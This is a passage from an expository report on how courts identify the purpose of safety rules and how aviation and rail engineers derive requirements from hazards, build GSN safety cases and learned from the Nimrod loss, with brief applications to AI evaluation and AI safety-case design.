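The European case about "material assets" adds a difficulty that remains even after a court has identified the purpose. Jutta Leth owned a house in the security zone of Vienna's airport. Austrian authorities had approved several extensions to the airport without an environmental assessment. Leth claimed €120,000 because the house had lost value, particularly from aircraft noise. The Austrian Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the duty to assess protected people against that kind of loss.

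The CJEU held that the duty to assess could protect against a harm that the authorities did not have to assess. They had to examine how noise would affect people using their homes, but not how it would affect house prices. The directive's protective purpose still included preventing a fall in price if that fall was a direct economic consequence of the noise. It did not include preventing a competitive disadvantage that did not come from the environmental effects.

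Leth still had to prove causation. The directive required an assessment but did not set rules for weighing the results or prohibit projects that harmed the environment. The authorities could have assessed the noise thoroughly and then approved the same extensions. The court therefore said that, in principle, the missing assessment did not by itself cause the fall in value, but it left the final decision on causation to the Austrian courts.

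The same problem could easily arise with AI evaluations. Suppose a framework requires a company to test whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, but places no conditions on release. The company skips the test, and someone later uses the model to make a poison. If the company could have released the model whatever the result, running the test might not have prevented the harm. To link the test to the harm, the framework also needs a requirement that depends on the result, such as a ban on release until an adequate safeguard is in place.

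### Porat's objection

Porat objects that when courts count only the risks that prompted a rule, wrongdoers escape liability for some of the harm their breach causes. The railings example illustrated this for statutes, and Porat extends it to ordinary negligence with an example based on an Israeli case. A doctor delivers a baby vaginally although its size calls for a caesarean. The baby dies because of a knot in the umbilical cord, which is unrelated to its size and which nobody had reason to suspect. A caesarean would have saved the baby.

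The arithmetic is the same as for the railings. If the operation is worthwhile only because it reduces both the risks connected with size and the ordinary risks of birth, doctors who are liable only for the risks connected with size may find it cheaper not to operate. Porat concludes that they should be liable for the ordinary risks too.

Porat would not hold people liable for everything that follows from a breach. The test is whether repeating the breach would make that kind of injury more likely. In a 1965 Connecticut case, a car had been parked longer than the ten hours allowed and allegedly blocked the view when another car hit and killed a child. The court rejected the claim against the parked car's driver because the time limit was not meant for the child's benefit. Porat would have rejected it because a driver who obeyed the limit would have parked somewhere else and blocked the view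 there. On this view, courts could decide many of the cases in which they appeal to purpose by asking about risk instead.

Geistfeld replies that the argument would abolish the limit. In *Gorris v Scott*, it was foreseeable that loose animals would be washed off the ship's deck, and liability would have encouraged the shipowner to install pens. Geistfeld doubts that courts always make a fundamental mistake when they apply the limit. This doubt is not a strong reply by itself, because Porat has a possible explanation: people looking for the cause of an accident notice the unusual risk and overlook the everyday one.

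Porat concedes a more damaging point, which is that lawmakers may have made a deliberate bargain. They may have required railings that ordinary negligence law would never demand and, in return, protected the employer from claims by visitors. A court that allowed those claims would be changing the bargain, even if more people would then install railings. But such a bargain is hard to detect unless someone wrote it down.

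### Geistfeld's objection

Geistfeld thinks American courts should look to safety statutes for decisions about policy, such as how much precaution a danger justifies. Courts often look instead for a decision about compensation, which most of these statutes don't contain. Courts are free to adopt the policy decisions in negligence cases, and they have good reason to, since legislatures and expert agencies are usually better placed than a jury to make them.

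A California case from 1976, *Tarasoff*, shows the difference. The court had to decide whether a psychotherapist must protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The legislature had not settled that question, but it had passed an evidence law under which a patient's conversations with a therapist lose their confidentiality if disclosure is necessary to prevent danger. The court adopted this balance between privacy and safety and held that the therapist had a duty to take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. It could do so without claiming that the evidence law had been written to create that duty.

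The approach also explains some decisions that a strict search for purpose cannot. In Alaska, a portable air tank exploded and badly injured a worker who was filling it. The tank did not meet an engineering code that state law had adopted, but the manufacturer argued that the regulation covered tanks in places of public assembly, not workplaces. In 1983 the court let the worker rely on the code anyway, because the manufacturer's duty to comply arose when it made the tank and did not depend on where the tank was later used.

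For Geistfeld, which risks a court can consider depends largely on whether the defendant already had a duty of care apart from the statute. The ordinary duty requires people to take a precaution if its burden is reasonable given the probability and size of the possible loss. If that duty already exists, a court can take the required precaution from the statute and still consider risks that the legislature did not. If the duty exists only because of the statute, the court counts only the risks that the statute regulates, and the usual limits on who can claim, and for what, apply in full. *Gorris v Scott* is a case of the second kind, because English law treated the statute itself as the source of the claim.

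This narrows the objection. A duty to inspect ships or assess airports usually comes from legislation, so Geistfeld's approach would often lead back to the purpose of the rule. Judges would also have to identify the policy decision from much the same wording and drafting papers. But that question would be easier to answer, because legislators who require stronger tanks have certainly thought about explosions, whether or not they considered lawsuits.

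### What the drafters could have recorded

Most of these disputes were about a purpose that the drafters could have stated in a sentence or two. They could have said whether the foundation check protected the owner's investment, whether the barge inspection protected nearby vessels, and whether the environmental assessment protected house prices. Judges had to work out the answers years later, in the airport case from a preamble and in the gun case partly from debates held in 1919.

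While they still remember, people drafting an AI evaluation requirement can record whom the test protects, which of their interests it protects and from what danger. They can also note which benefits are secondary purposes and which are side effects. This will not prevent every dispute. The Dutch drafters had written that their Medicines Act was only about public health, and Pfizer's case still went to the Supreme Court twice. But the judges could rely on the drafters' explanation when they had to decide what the Act was for.

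## Deriving safety requirements from hazards in aviation and rail

The judges in the cases above had a rule and needed to know which danger it addressed. Aircraft and railway engineers start with the danger and derive requirements from it, so a requirement normally has a recorded reason from the beginning. They also decide how rare each danger has to be.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires makers of large aircraft to show that dangerous failures are sufficiently unlikely, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an acceptable way to do so. Manufacturers usually also rely on three industry documents: ARP4754B for developing the aircraft and its systems, DO-178C for software, and the engineering society SAE's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) for the safety assessment.

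### Listing the hazards

An aircraft maker begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down on the ground, and ask what would happen if it could not do so or did it at the wrong moment. They start before the design is settled, so the list doesn't depend on how the brakes work. Each hazard they identify is called a "failure condition", meaning that failures or errors help to cause it.

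The original 1996 edition of ARP4761 had a single assessment of this kind. According to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, the 2023 revision splits it into one for the aircraft and one for its systems. The aircraft assessment is useful because two moderate failures can be dangerous together. A pilot who loses the brakes on one side can correct the pull with the rudder or the nose wheel, unless those have also failed.

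SAE's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* works through the method for the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) rebuilds the example as a computer model for Boeing and an Italian research foundation. The example uses the previous edition of ARP4754, but its main steps still apply. One hazard in the example is the loss of all wheel braking during a landing or an abandoned take-off, whether or not the crew receives a warning.

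### Severity and probability

Engineers then put each hazard into one of five classes according to its effects. The FAA's limits are average probabilities per flight hour. The last column shows the DO-178C level for software that could cause the hazard.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |
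| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10^-3 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10^-5 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10^-7 | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | A |

In the brake example, the loss of all wheel braking has to be "extremely remote", the FAA's term for the 10^-7 limit. Brakes that come on by themselves have separate entries for different stages of take-off. If all the wheels lock while the aircraft can still stop on the runway, the limit is again 10^-7. If all the wheels brake once the aircraft is going too fast to stop, the limit is 10^-9 because the consequences are worse, even though the fault may be the same.

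The figure of 10^-9 has a fairly rough origin. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that system failures caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that these failures should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed there were no more than 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share, or 10^-9 per flight hour. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service, but it does not treat them as targets for the accident rate.

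A low calculated probability isn't enough by itself. A design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be. The FAA also doesn't accept a result of 10^-9 if experience suggests that the hazard can occur.

### From the aircraft to its parts

The limit applies to the hazard, so engineers have to divide it among the parts that suppliers build, such as valves and computers. They often use a fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top and the failures that could cause it below. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes how they combine the logic of the tree with rules of thumb to give each part its share of the limit. If either of two rare failures would cause the hazard, the hazard's probability is roughly the sum of theirs. If both have to happen, it is the product, provided that the failures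 are independent.

The first brake design had one control computer and one hydraulic circuit, with a reserve tank of pressurised fluid called an accumulator. Bozzano and colleagues found 17 single failures that would each disable all the brakes. The total probability of losing all the brakes was 1.45 × 10^-4, far above the limit. Yet the probability that all the wheels would brake without a command was only 2.5 × 10^-11. Engineers have to check a design against each hazard separately, because they can infer little about one hazard from a good result for another.

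SAE's example adds two requirements based on experience in service. One requires the brakes to have at least two independent sources of hydraulic pressure, and the other requires a two-channel computer and more than one way of braking. If each of two braking systems has a 10^-4 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 10^-8. But if the systems share a power supply that has a 10^-6 chance of failing, the shared supply accounts for almost all the risk.

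Software doesn't wear out, so engineers have no ordinary failure rate to put in the fault tree. Instead, they assign the software a level from A to E, which determines how much checking it needs. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. At level A, for example, tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

### Checking the design and tracing the links

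Once the design is final, engineers repeat the analysis and add evidence such as test results and failure rates from service. They pay particular attention to failures that nobody would notice. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two parts to fail, and the combined probability is 10^-9. The design is still unacceptable because one part can stay broken for 1,000 hours before a check reveals it, which gives it a 4 in 1,000 chance of having already failed. The FAA sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 so that fewer flights take off one failure away from a catastrophe. If the calculation depends on regular checks, those checks can become compulsory maintenance tasks.

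Engineers also record how each item connects to the next. For the brakes, the chain runs from the loss of braking to the 10^-7 limit, then to the requirement for two hydraulic sources, the second pump and the tests of that pump. A reader can follow the chain down from a hazard to check whether it has a safeguard and whether evidence supports that safeguard. The chain can also be followed up from a part to see why it is there, so a designer who wants to save weight by removing the second pump can see that it is there to prevent the loss of braking.

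Under DO-178C, the chain continues through the software requirements to the code and its tests, and developers trace it in both directions. They have to explain or remove any code that does not trace to a requirement.

Good records also make harmless changes easier. In SAE's example, the designers replaced two brake computers with a single two-channel unit, which was cheaper and easier to install and maintain. They could do so with some confidence because they knew which safety limits the new unit had to meet. Outsiders may not see all of these records. SAE notes that the brake hazard assessment goes to regulators, while some other documents stay inside the company.

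### Derived requirements

Some requirements come from a design decision and cannot be traced to a hazard or a higher-level requirement. ARP4754B and DO-178C call these derived requirements. For instance, a programmer might decide that the brake computer should ignore very short pedal signals, to filter out electrical noise. The developers have to explain why the requirement exists and send it back to the people doing the safety assessment, who check whether it affects any hazard.

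Aviation has its own check on rules with no known hazard behind them. The check gives later reviewers a reason for each rule and gives the safety team a chance to notice if a seemingly harmless rule is dangerous.

The third brake design had a rule of the second sort, a derived requirement that placed the accumulator between the valve that selects the hydraulic circuit and the anti-skid valve. A faulty accumulator in that position could send pressure to the brakes while the normal system was working and cause unintended braking. The requirement also conflicted with an older one that the backup system stay off while the normal system was in use. In the fourth design, the accumulator is on the other side of the selector valve.

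Bozzano and colleagues found that the second design already had this flaw, which SAE's account omits. They used their software to check whether a brake could ever receive pressure from both circuits at once. In under ten minutes, it found a case in which the backup pump lost its supply, the accumulator released its pressure, and one wheel's brake received fluid from both circuits.

Some writing about AI gives the term "derived safety requirements" another meaning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses it for requirements that follow from an industry's regulations and standards, which is almost the opposite of the aviation sense.

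### The rail procedure

European railways use similar ideas but divide the work more clearly between the railway and its suppliers. The standard EN 50126 covers a railway system from the first concept to its removal, and EN 50129 covers the safety of electronic signalling. The railway sets a tolerable hazard rate per hour for each hazard, and the supplier has to show that its equipment stays within that rate. They maintain a hazard log that records each hazard's causes, requirements, evidence, owner and status.

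The supplier divides the tolerable rate among the functions that could cause the hazard. Each function's share determines its safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Tolerable failures per hour | Failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to under 10^-8 | 1 to under 10 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to under 10^-7 | 10 to under 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to under 10^-6 | 100 to under 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to under 10^-5 | 1,000 to under 10,000 |

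The numerical rate applies to random failures, such as a broken motor. The level also determines how strictly the supplier must design, review and test the function. These stricter practices are meant to catch design mistakes, for which nobody can calculate a reliable rate.

Some railway safeguards work only if the operator carries out certain tasks, such as testing a sensor every few months. The supplier lists these tasks as safety-related application conditions and gives them to the operator.

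*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) adds legal duties for significant changes to a railway. The company proposing the change can deal with a hazard by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. *Code of practice*, from the EU's rail agency (ERA), defines such a code as written rules that can control one or more specific hazards, so the company has to match the code to the hazard. For example, a standard on electric shocks from barrier motors would not control the hazard of a barrier that stays up. German courts make much the same distinction when they ask which danger a rule addresses.

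An independent assessor then examines the work. According to ERA's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, the assessor checks both whether the company applied the process correctly and the results, which is close to checking adherence and adequacy. The company may disagree with the assessor's report, but it must document its reasons.

The Regulation also sets common design targets, so that one country can accept equipment approved in another. Since a 2015 amendment, the target has been 10^-9 per operating hour for failures that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident affecting a group of people. It is 10^-7 if the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one.

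### A level crossing, from first entry to closure

Suppose a railway plans to install a new type of automatic level crossing at 1,000 places. When a train approaches, a detector on the track alerts a controller, which lowers the barriers. The figures below are invented, and all rates are per billion hours.

| Stage | What the hazard log records |
|---|---|
| Identification | Hazard 12: crossing open to road traffic when a train arrives. Causes: detector misses train, controller fails, barriers stay up. Owner: railway. Status: open |
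| Risk assessment | Tolerable rate: 100. Assumption from accident records: 1 in 20 occurrences is fatal |
| Allocation | Train detection 20 (SIL 3), controller 5 (SIL 4), barriers 50 (SIL 3), reserve 25. Owner: supplier |
| First design | Barriers stay up at a rate of 30,000, far over the limit. New requirement: signal stays red until sensors confirm that the barriers are down |
| Second design | Detection 15, controller 3, barriers 30, total 48. Calculations and test reports attached. Condition for operator: test barrier sensors every 2,000 hours |
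| Independent assessment | Operator's maintenance plan has only yearly tests. Status: still open |
| Closure | Operator accepts the condition and changes the plan. Assessor's report attached. Owner: operator. Status: closed |

The railway bases the tolerable rate on its aim that equipment failures at these crossings cause no more than about one fatal collision in 20 years. A thousand crossings operate for about 175 million hours in that time, so the limit is between five and six fatal collisions per billion hours, which the railway rounds down to five. If 1 in 20 occurrences of the hazard is fatal, it can tolerate 100 occurrences per billion hours.

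The first design fails because the barrier motors would have to be 600 times more reliable. The supplier instead adds sensors and a signal far enough from the crossing for a train to stop. Now the hazard occurs only if the barriers stay up after the sensors have failed unnoticed. The sensors fail about once per million hours. With a test every 2,000 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours on average, so the sensors have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of order when needed. That reduces the hazard rate from 30,000 to 30, as long as nothing disables the motors and sensors together.

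With yearly tests, a failure would go unnoticed for an average of 4,380 hours. The barriers alone would then contribute about 131 occurrences per billion hours, more than the limit for the whole crossing. The hazard would not be under control, even though the supplier had made no mistake and the equipment was the same. Under the EU Regulation, a hazard that one company transfers to another counts as controlled only when the second company has assessed it and everyone concerned agrees on the solution. If maintenance staff miss a test after the hazard is closed, their manager can use the log to look up which hazard the missed test affects and by roughly how much.

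However, the red signal would delay trains unless the barriers came down earlier, and some drivers who get tired of waiting will steer around them. The new requirement therefore goes back to the risk assessment, and this behavior is added to the log as hazard 13.

### What the numbers rest on

These calculations are possible because engineers know a great deal about the parts. They can use physics to calculate a train's stopping distance. They have records of how similar motors and valves performed over many hours of service, and next year's motor will probably be much like this year's. The FAA's method assumes that a part fails at a steady rate after its early faults are over and before it wears out.

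Even in aviation the data can be poor. The FAA acknowledges that failure rates are seldom precise, and for the two most serious classes it may accept a result up to three times the limit. Its list of accepted probabilities includes two figures for how often a flight needs a stall warning. The figure from in-service observation, 1 in 100 flights, is 2,500 times the figure from a 2017 Dutch study, 4 in a million.

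Assumptions about the surroundings can also become outdated. If the road over the crossing gets busier and 1 in 10 occurrences is fatal instead of 1 in 20, the tolerable rate falls from 100 to 50. The equipment's rate of 48 would be barely within that limit, and testing a sensor late could push it over.

When no meaningful probability is available, the FAA sometimes sets requirements without one, while still connecting them clearly to a hazard. It exempts certain single brake failures from the usual limits because their circumstances vary too much for anyone to predict the outcome or frequency, and because another rule ensures that they can at most double the aircraft's braking distance. For some emergency lighting and escape equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests because it cannot estimate the probability of every kind of evacuation.

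### Software and people

Engineers would have to run a program for roughly a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to show by testing alone that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The software levels instead set standards for how people develop and check the program. Meeting level A is good evidence of care, but it does not establish a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. A program can also meet every requirement and still cause an accident because one of the requirements was wrong.

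The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response is not too demanding, engineers may assume that the crew will respond correctly.

Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognise and counter an automatic system if it wrongly pushed the nose down, and classed that failure in normal flight as major, not catastrophic. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane triggered the system. The crews could not regain control, and 346 people died. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failures and of pilots' response times, which is one purpose of the 2024 guidance.

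Some researchers think the standard process tends to miss hazards of this kind. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes a report from MIT on the wheel-brake example in the original ARP4761. The report used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and interactions even when no part has failed. It found hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* attributes the difficulty to growing complexity, which makes flawed requirements harder to recognise.

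STPA was developed at MIT, so the comparison was not entirely neutral. But *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017) applied a different method to ARP4761's example and also found three possible causal paths that were not obvious there, including one involving the aircrew and one involving the environment. Regulators have shown interest in STPA too, through a joint study by the FAA, other aviation authorities and NASA. The criticisms of ARP4761 concern its original edition, and the 2023 revision puts more emphasis on the aircraft as a whole.

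The calculations are hard to apply to frontier AI models. Developers change the models often, and a new model can behave differently from the last, so old failure data may not apply. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to struggle with such systems. They also mention long-standing reservations about integrity levels in other industries, but think equivalent standards for particular AI hazards could be useful. A hazard log is less demanding because developers can record a hazard's causes, assumptions, owners and conditions even if they have to leave the rate blank.

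## Arguing that the requirements are enough

A complete hazard log shows that every listed hazard has a requirement and every requirement has evidence. It doesn't show that the list contains all the hazards, or that the requirements are strict enough to control them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite that uses AI to spot wildfires and alert the emergency services. The engineers identified two hazards: the services could miss a fire, or they could waste time on a fire that doesn't exist. They wrote four requirements, with at least one for each hazard. One requires the system to identify 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures.

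Anyone who relies on the system will want to know why it is acceptable to miss one in 20 of the fires that the instrument captures, and what happens to fires that it never captures, perhaps because of cloud. They will also want a reason to believe that there are only two hazards. A safety case has to contain an argument that answers such questions. Otherwise readers have to work out for themselves why the requirements and test results show that the system is safe.

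### Goal Structuring Notation

According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, engineers used to write safety arguments almost entirely in prose, which was often unclear and badly structured. Researchers at York developed GSN in the early 1990s to set out these arguments as diagrams. Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at York included a step-by-step method for constructing such an argument. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2004) also recommends developing the argument alongside the system, so that the argument can still influence the design.

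The current rules are in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines six main elements.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence that can be true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how smaller goals support a larger one |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence, such as a test report |
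| Context | Rounded box | Information that readers need to interpret a claim, such as the setting or the meaning of a term |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author relies on without supporting it |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for wording a goal, or choosing a strategy, in a particular way |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A "SupportedBy" arrow has a solid head and runs from a claim to the reasons for believing it. It can lead from a goal to smaller goals, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to the goals it introduces. An "InContextOf" arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification.

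No goal may support itself, even indirectly through other goals. A context or assumption applies to everything below the element it qualifies, so the author needs to state it only once. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. Strategies help the reader but don't change the logic, because the smaller goals must be enough to support the larger one whether or not anyone explains why.

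In Kelly's method, the author writes the top goal and defines its terms, then chooses a strategy and states what that strategy relies on. The author next breaks the goal into smaller and smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not yet developed that part of the argument.

### An argument for the level crossing

The log for the automatic level crossing already contains most of the material for a small GSN argument. Hazard 12 was that the crossing is open to road traffic when a train arrives. The figures are still invented, and all rates are per billion hours.

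| Element | Text | Place in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Hazard 12 occurs at a tolerable rate. | Top claim |
| Context C1 | The tolerable rate is 100 at each crossing of the new type. | Defines "tolerable" in G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Argument over each cause in the hazard log | Supports G1 |
| Assumption A1 | The log lists every cause of the hazard. | Applies to S1 |
| Justification J1 | Any one cause can produce the hazard, so their rates add up. | Explains S1 |
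| Goal G2 | Detector and controller failures cause the hazard at a rate of at most 18. | Supports G1 through S1 |
| Goal G3 | Barriers that stay up cause the hazard at a rate of at most 30. | Supports G1 through S1 |
| Assumption A2 | No single event disables the barrier motors and the sensors together. | Applies to G3 |
| Goal G4 | Maintenance staff test the sensors every 2,000 hours. | Supports G3 |
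| Solution Sn1 | Supplier's calculations and test reports | Supports G2 and G3 |
| Solution Sn2 | Operator's maintenance plan | Supports G4 |

If G2 and G3 are true, the total rate is at most 48, well within the limit of 100. But a careful reader would challenge the argument in several places.

The first is A1, because the argument offers no support for it. Suppose two trains pass in quick succession, and a mistake in the controller's design raises the barriers before the second arrives. If that cause isn't in the log, the total leaves it out and the argument looks just as good. The supplier could turn A1 into a goal and support it with evidence of how engineers searched for causes. *The BIG Argument* does something similar for hazards. A black square on its diagram leads to a separate argument about how engineers generated, reviewed and updated their list of hazardous situations.

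A2 is also doubtful. A lightning strike might stop the motors and leave the sensors stuck on "down". If that happened once in ten million hours, it would add 100 to the rate and take the total to 148. Ten million hours is over 1,100 years at one crossing, but with 1,000 crossings the railway could expect such a strike roughly once a year.

Sn2 is weak evidence for G4 because a plan shows only that the operator intends to run the tests, and late tests could push the rate over the limit. Signed records of completed tests would be better evidence.

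Finally, a reader could question C1, because the limit of 100 depends on an estimate that 1 in 20 occurrences is fatal. Even if every element is sound, G1 covers only one hazard, so Hazard 13, drivers who steer around the barriers, needs its own argument.

As the Safety-Critical Systems Club says in the GSN standard, the notation records an argument but does not establish that it is true, so these points remain open. But it lets a reader quickly find the doubtful statements and say exactly which one is wrong.

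### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, which published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The inquiry concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and entered a compartment in the lower fuselage, where a very hot air duct ignited it. A leaking fuel coupling was the second most likely source. On the first explanation, no part had failed. The valve that released the fuel and the duct were both working as designed, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard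 Analysis (ZHA)*, use the term "zonal hazard" for an unsafe interaction between systems caused by their relative positions. Engineers who examine each part's failures separately can easily miss such a hazard.

The Nimrod did have a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third, between 2001 and 2005. The safety case listed the fire hazard from the duct as hazard H73. According to the review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". H73 was in both groups. The project team later classified it as "tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader said afterwards that they had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would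 have led to further action.

The safety case also gave reasons for thinking that the fire risk was low. The Military Aviation Authority compares them with the real aircraft.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| Hot air passed through the duct only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used the duct throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
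| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and by 2006 there was a leak every fortnight |

A reader who traced the fire hazard through these documents would have found safeguards listed against it, including one that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority suggests that this false claim could also have discouraged people from thinking harder about the hazard. A mechanic or a member of the aircrew could have corrected most of the statements in the table. But nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. The complete version was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

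The review blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case had become form-filling. At the handover meetings, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ, the defence company meant to give independent advice, approved the work without reading any of the reports. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised.

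### Starting from the conclusion

Even a conscientious author can go wrong, because a safety case starts with the claim that the author hopes to prove. People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An engineer who asks how the brakes could fail looks for problems, while one whose task is to show that the brakes are safe has a reason to stop looking once there is enough supporting evidence.

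Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, described many military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies for this reason. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases might do harm even if they cost nothing. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reply in *Safety Cases* that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that the worry about confirmation bias is credible.

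GSN can make the problem worse. None of its six main elements is for evidence against a claim, so an author who uses only those has nowhere obvious to put it. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams several yards long and warned that complexity can give false comfort. Kelly had raised similar concerns in January 2008, well before the Nimrod inquiry finished. One trap Kelly described is a diagram that cites the hazard log as evidence that engineers have dealt acceptably with all identified hazards. The Nimrod's log showed that 40 per cent of the hazards were still open.

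### Recorded doubts

One remedy is to make authors write down reasons why their argument might be wrong. Safety engineers often call such a reason a "defeater". It can challenge a claim directly or challenge the step from the evidence to the claim. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists "dialectic", which covers arguments and counter-arguments, among the main changes in the latest edition. *Syntax in YAML*, the instructions for a program that draws GSN diagrams, includes a "counter goal" for an opposing claim and a "counter solution" for the evidence behind it.

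At the level crossing, a reviewer could add the counter goal "A lightning strike can disable the motors and sensors together" and cite an incident at another crossing as the counter solution. The supplier could answer with tests of the surge protection, or raise the rate in G3 to allow for lightning. If the supplier did neither, the doubt would stay in the diagram, and whoever approves the crossing would have to decide whether to accept that doubt. The Nimrod's repair records could have been a counter solution to the claim that couplings hardly ever leaked.

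This works only if somebody thinks of the right doubts. An author who is sure that the aircraft is safe may record a few doubts that are easy to answer and feel more confident as a result.

### Independent challenge

Someone other than the author therefore needs to look for the serious doubts. Kelly observed that safety cases require people who can build arguments and people who can find flaws in them, and that organisations often neglect the second skill. The standard treats critical evaluation as essential while an argument is being written, when it is approved and whenever it is changed.

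QinetiQ's role shows that formal independence is not enough. The reviewer also needs time, technical knowledge and a willingness to reject the work. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had found the same weakness some years before the Nimrod accident. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

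Haddon-Cave's review recommended that the military write its safety cases itself and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. They would certainly have known that the compartment had no fire suppression. But they might also have shared the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, so their involvement can't replace an outside review.

The review also proposed the name "risk cases", to remind authors that they were managing risk and not assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. The name probably matters less than the top claim. Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". An author who follows this advice has to name the risks, and can admit that some still need work.

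### Keeping the argument current

An argument can be sound when written and wrong a few years later. The Nimrod's designers added the duct in about 1969, an air-conditioning system that used it in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Each change made the fire more likely, and the aircraft were also ageing. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old aircraft tended to describe them as designed and to ignore wear.

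*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which applies GSN to this problem, notes that many safety cases never state their assumptions or context. Engineers then have to investigate which claims a change affects. In a GSN diagram, they can start from the changed element. For example, if heavier traffic lowers the tolerable rate at the crossing, they replace the figure in C1 and check whether the rates in the goals below it still add up to less than the new figure.

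The diagram is useful only if people look at it. Kelly called a safety case that nobody consults after its approval "shelf-ware". Feakins and colleagues see a related problem in safety cases for frontier AI, which often focus on whether a model is safe to release and give little space to decisions made during its development. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe mainly because of careful engineering decisions during development, and tests are one part of the argument for their safety.

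### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little good evidence either way, and supporters of safety cases admit this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work at York, where GSN began, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The most relevant study they found, from 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Several large projects have reported success, but the researchers regard these reports as little more than detailed anecdotes. *The BIG Argument* adds that industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

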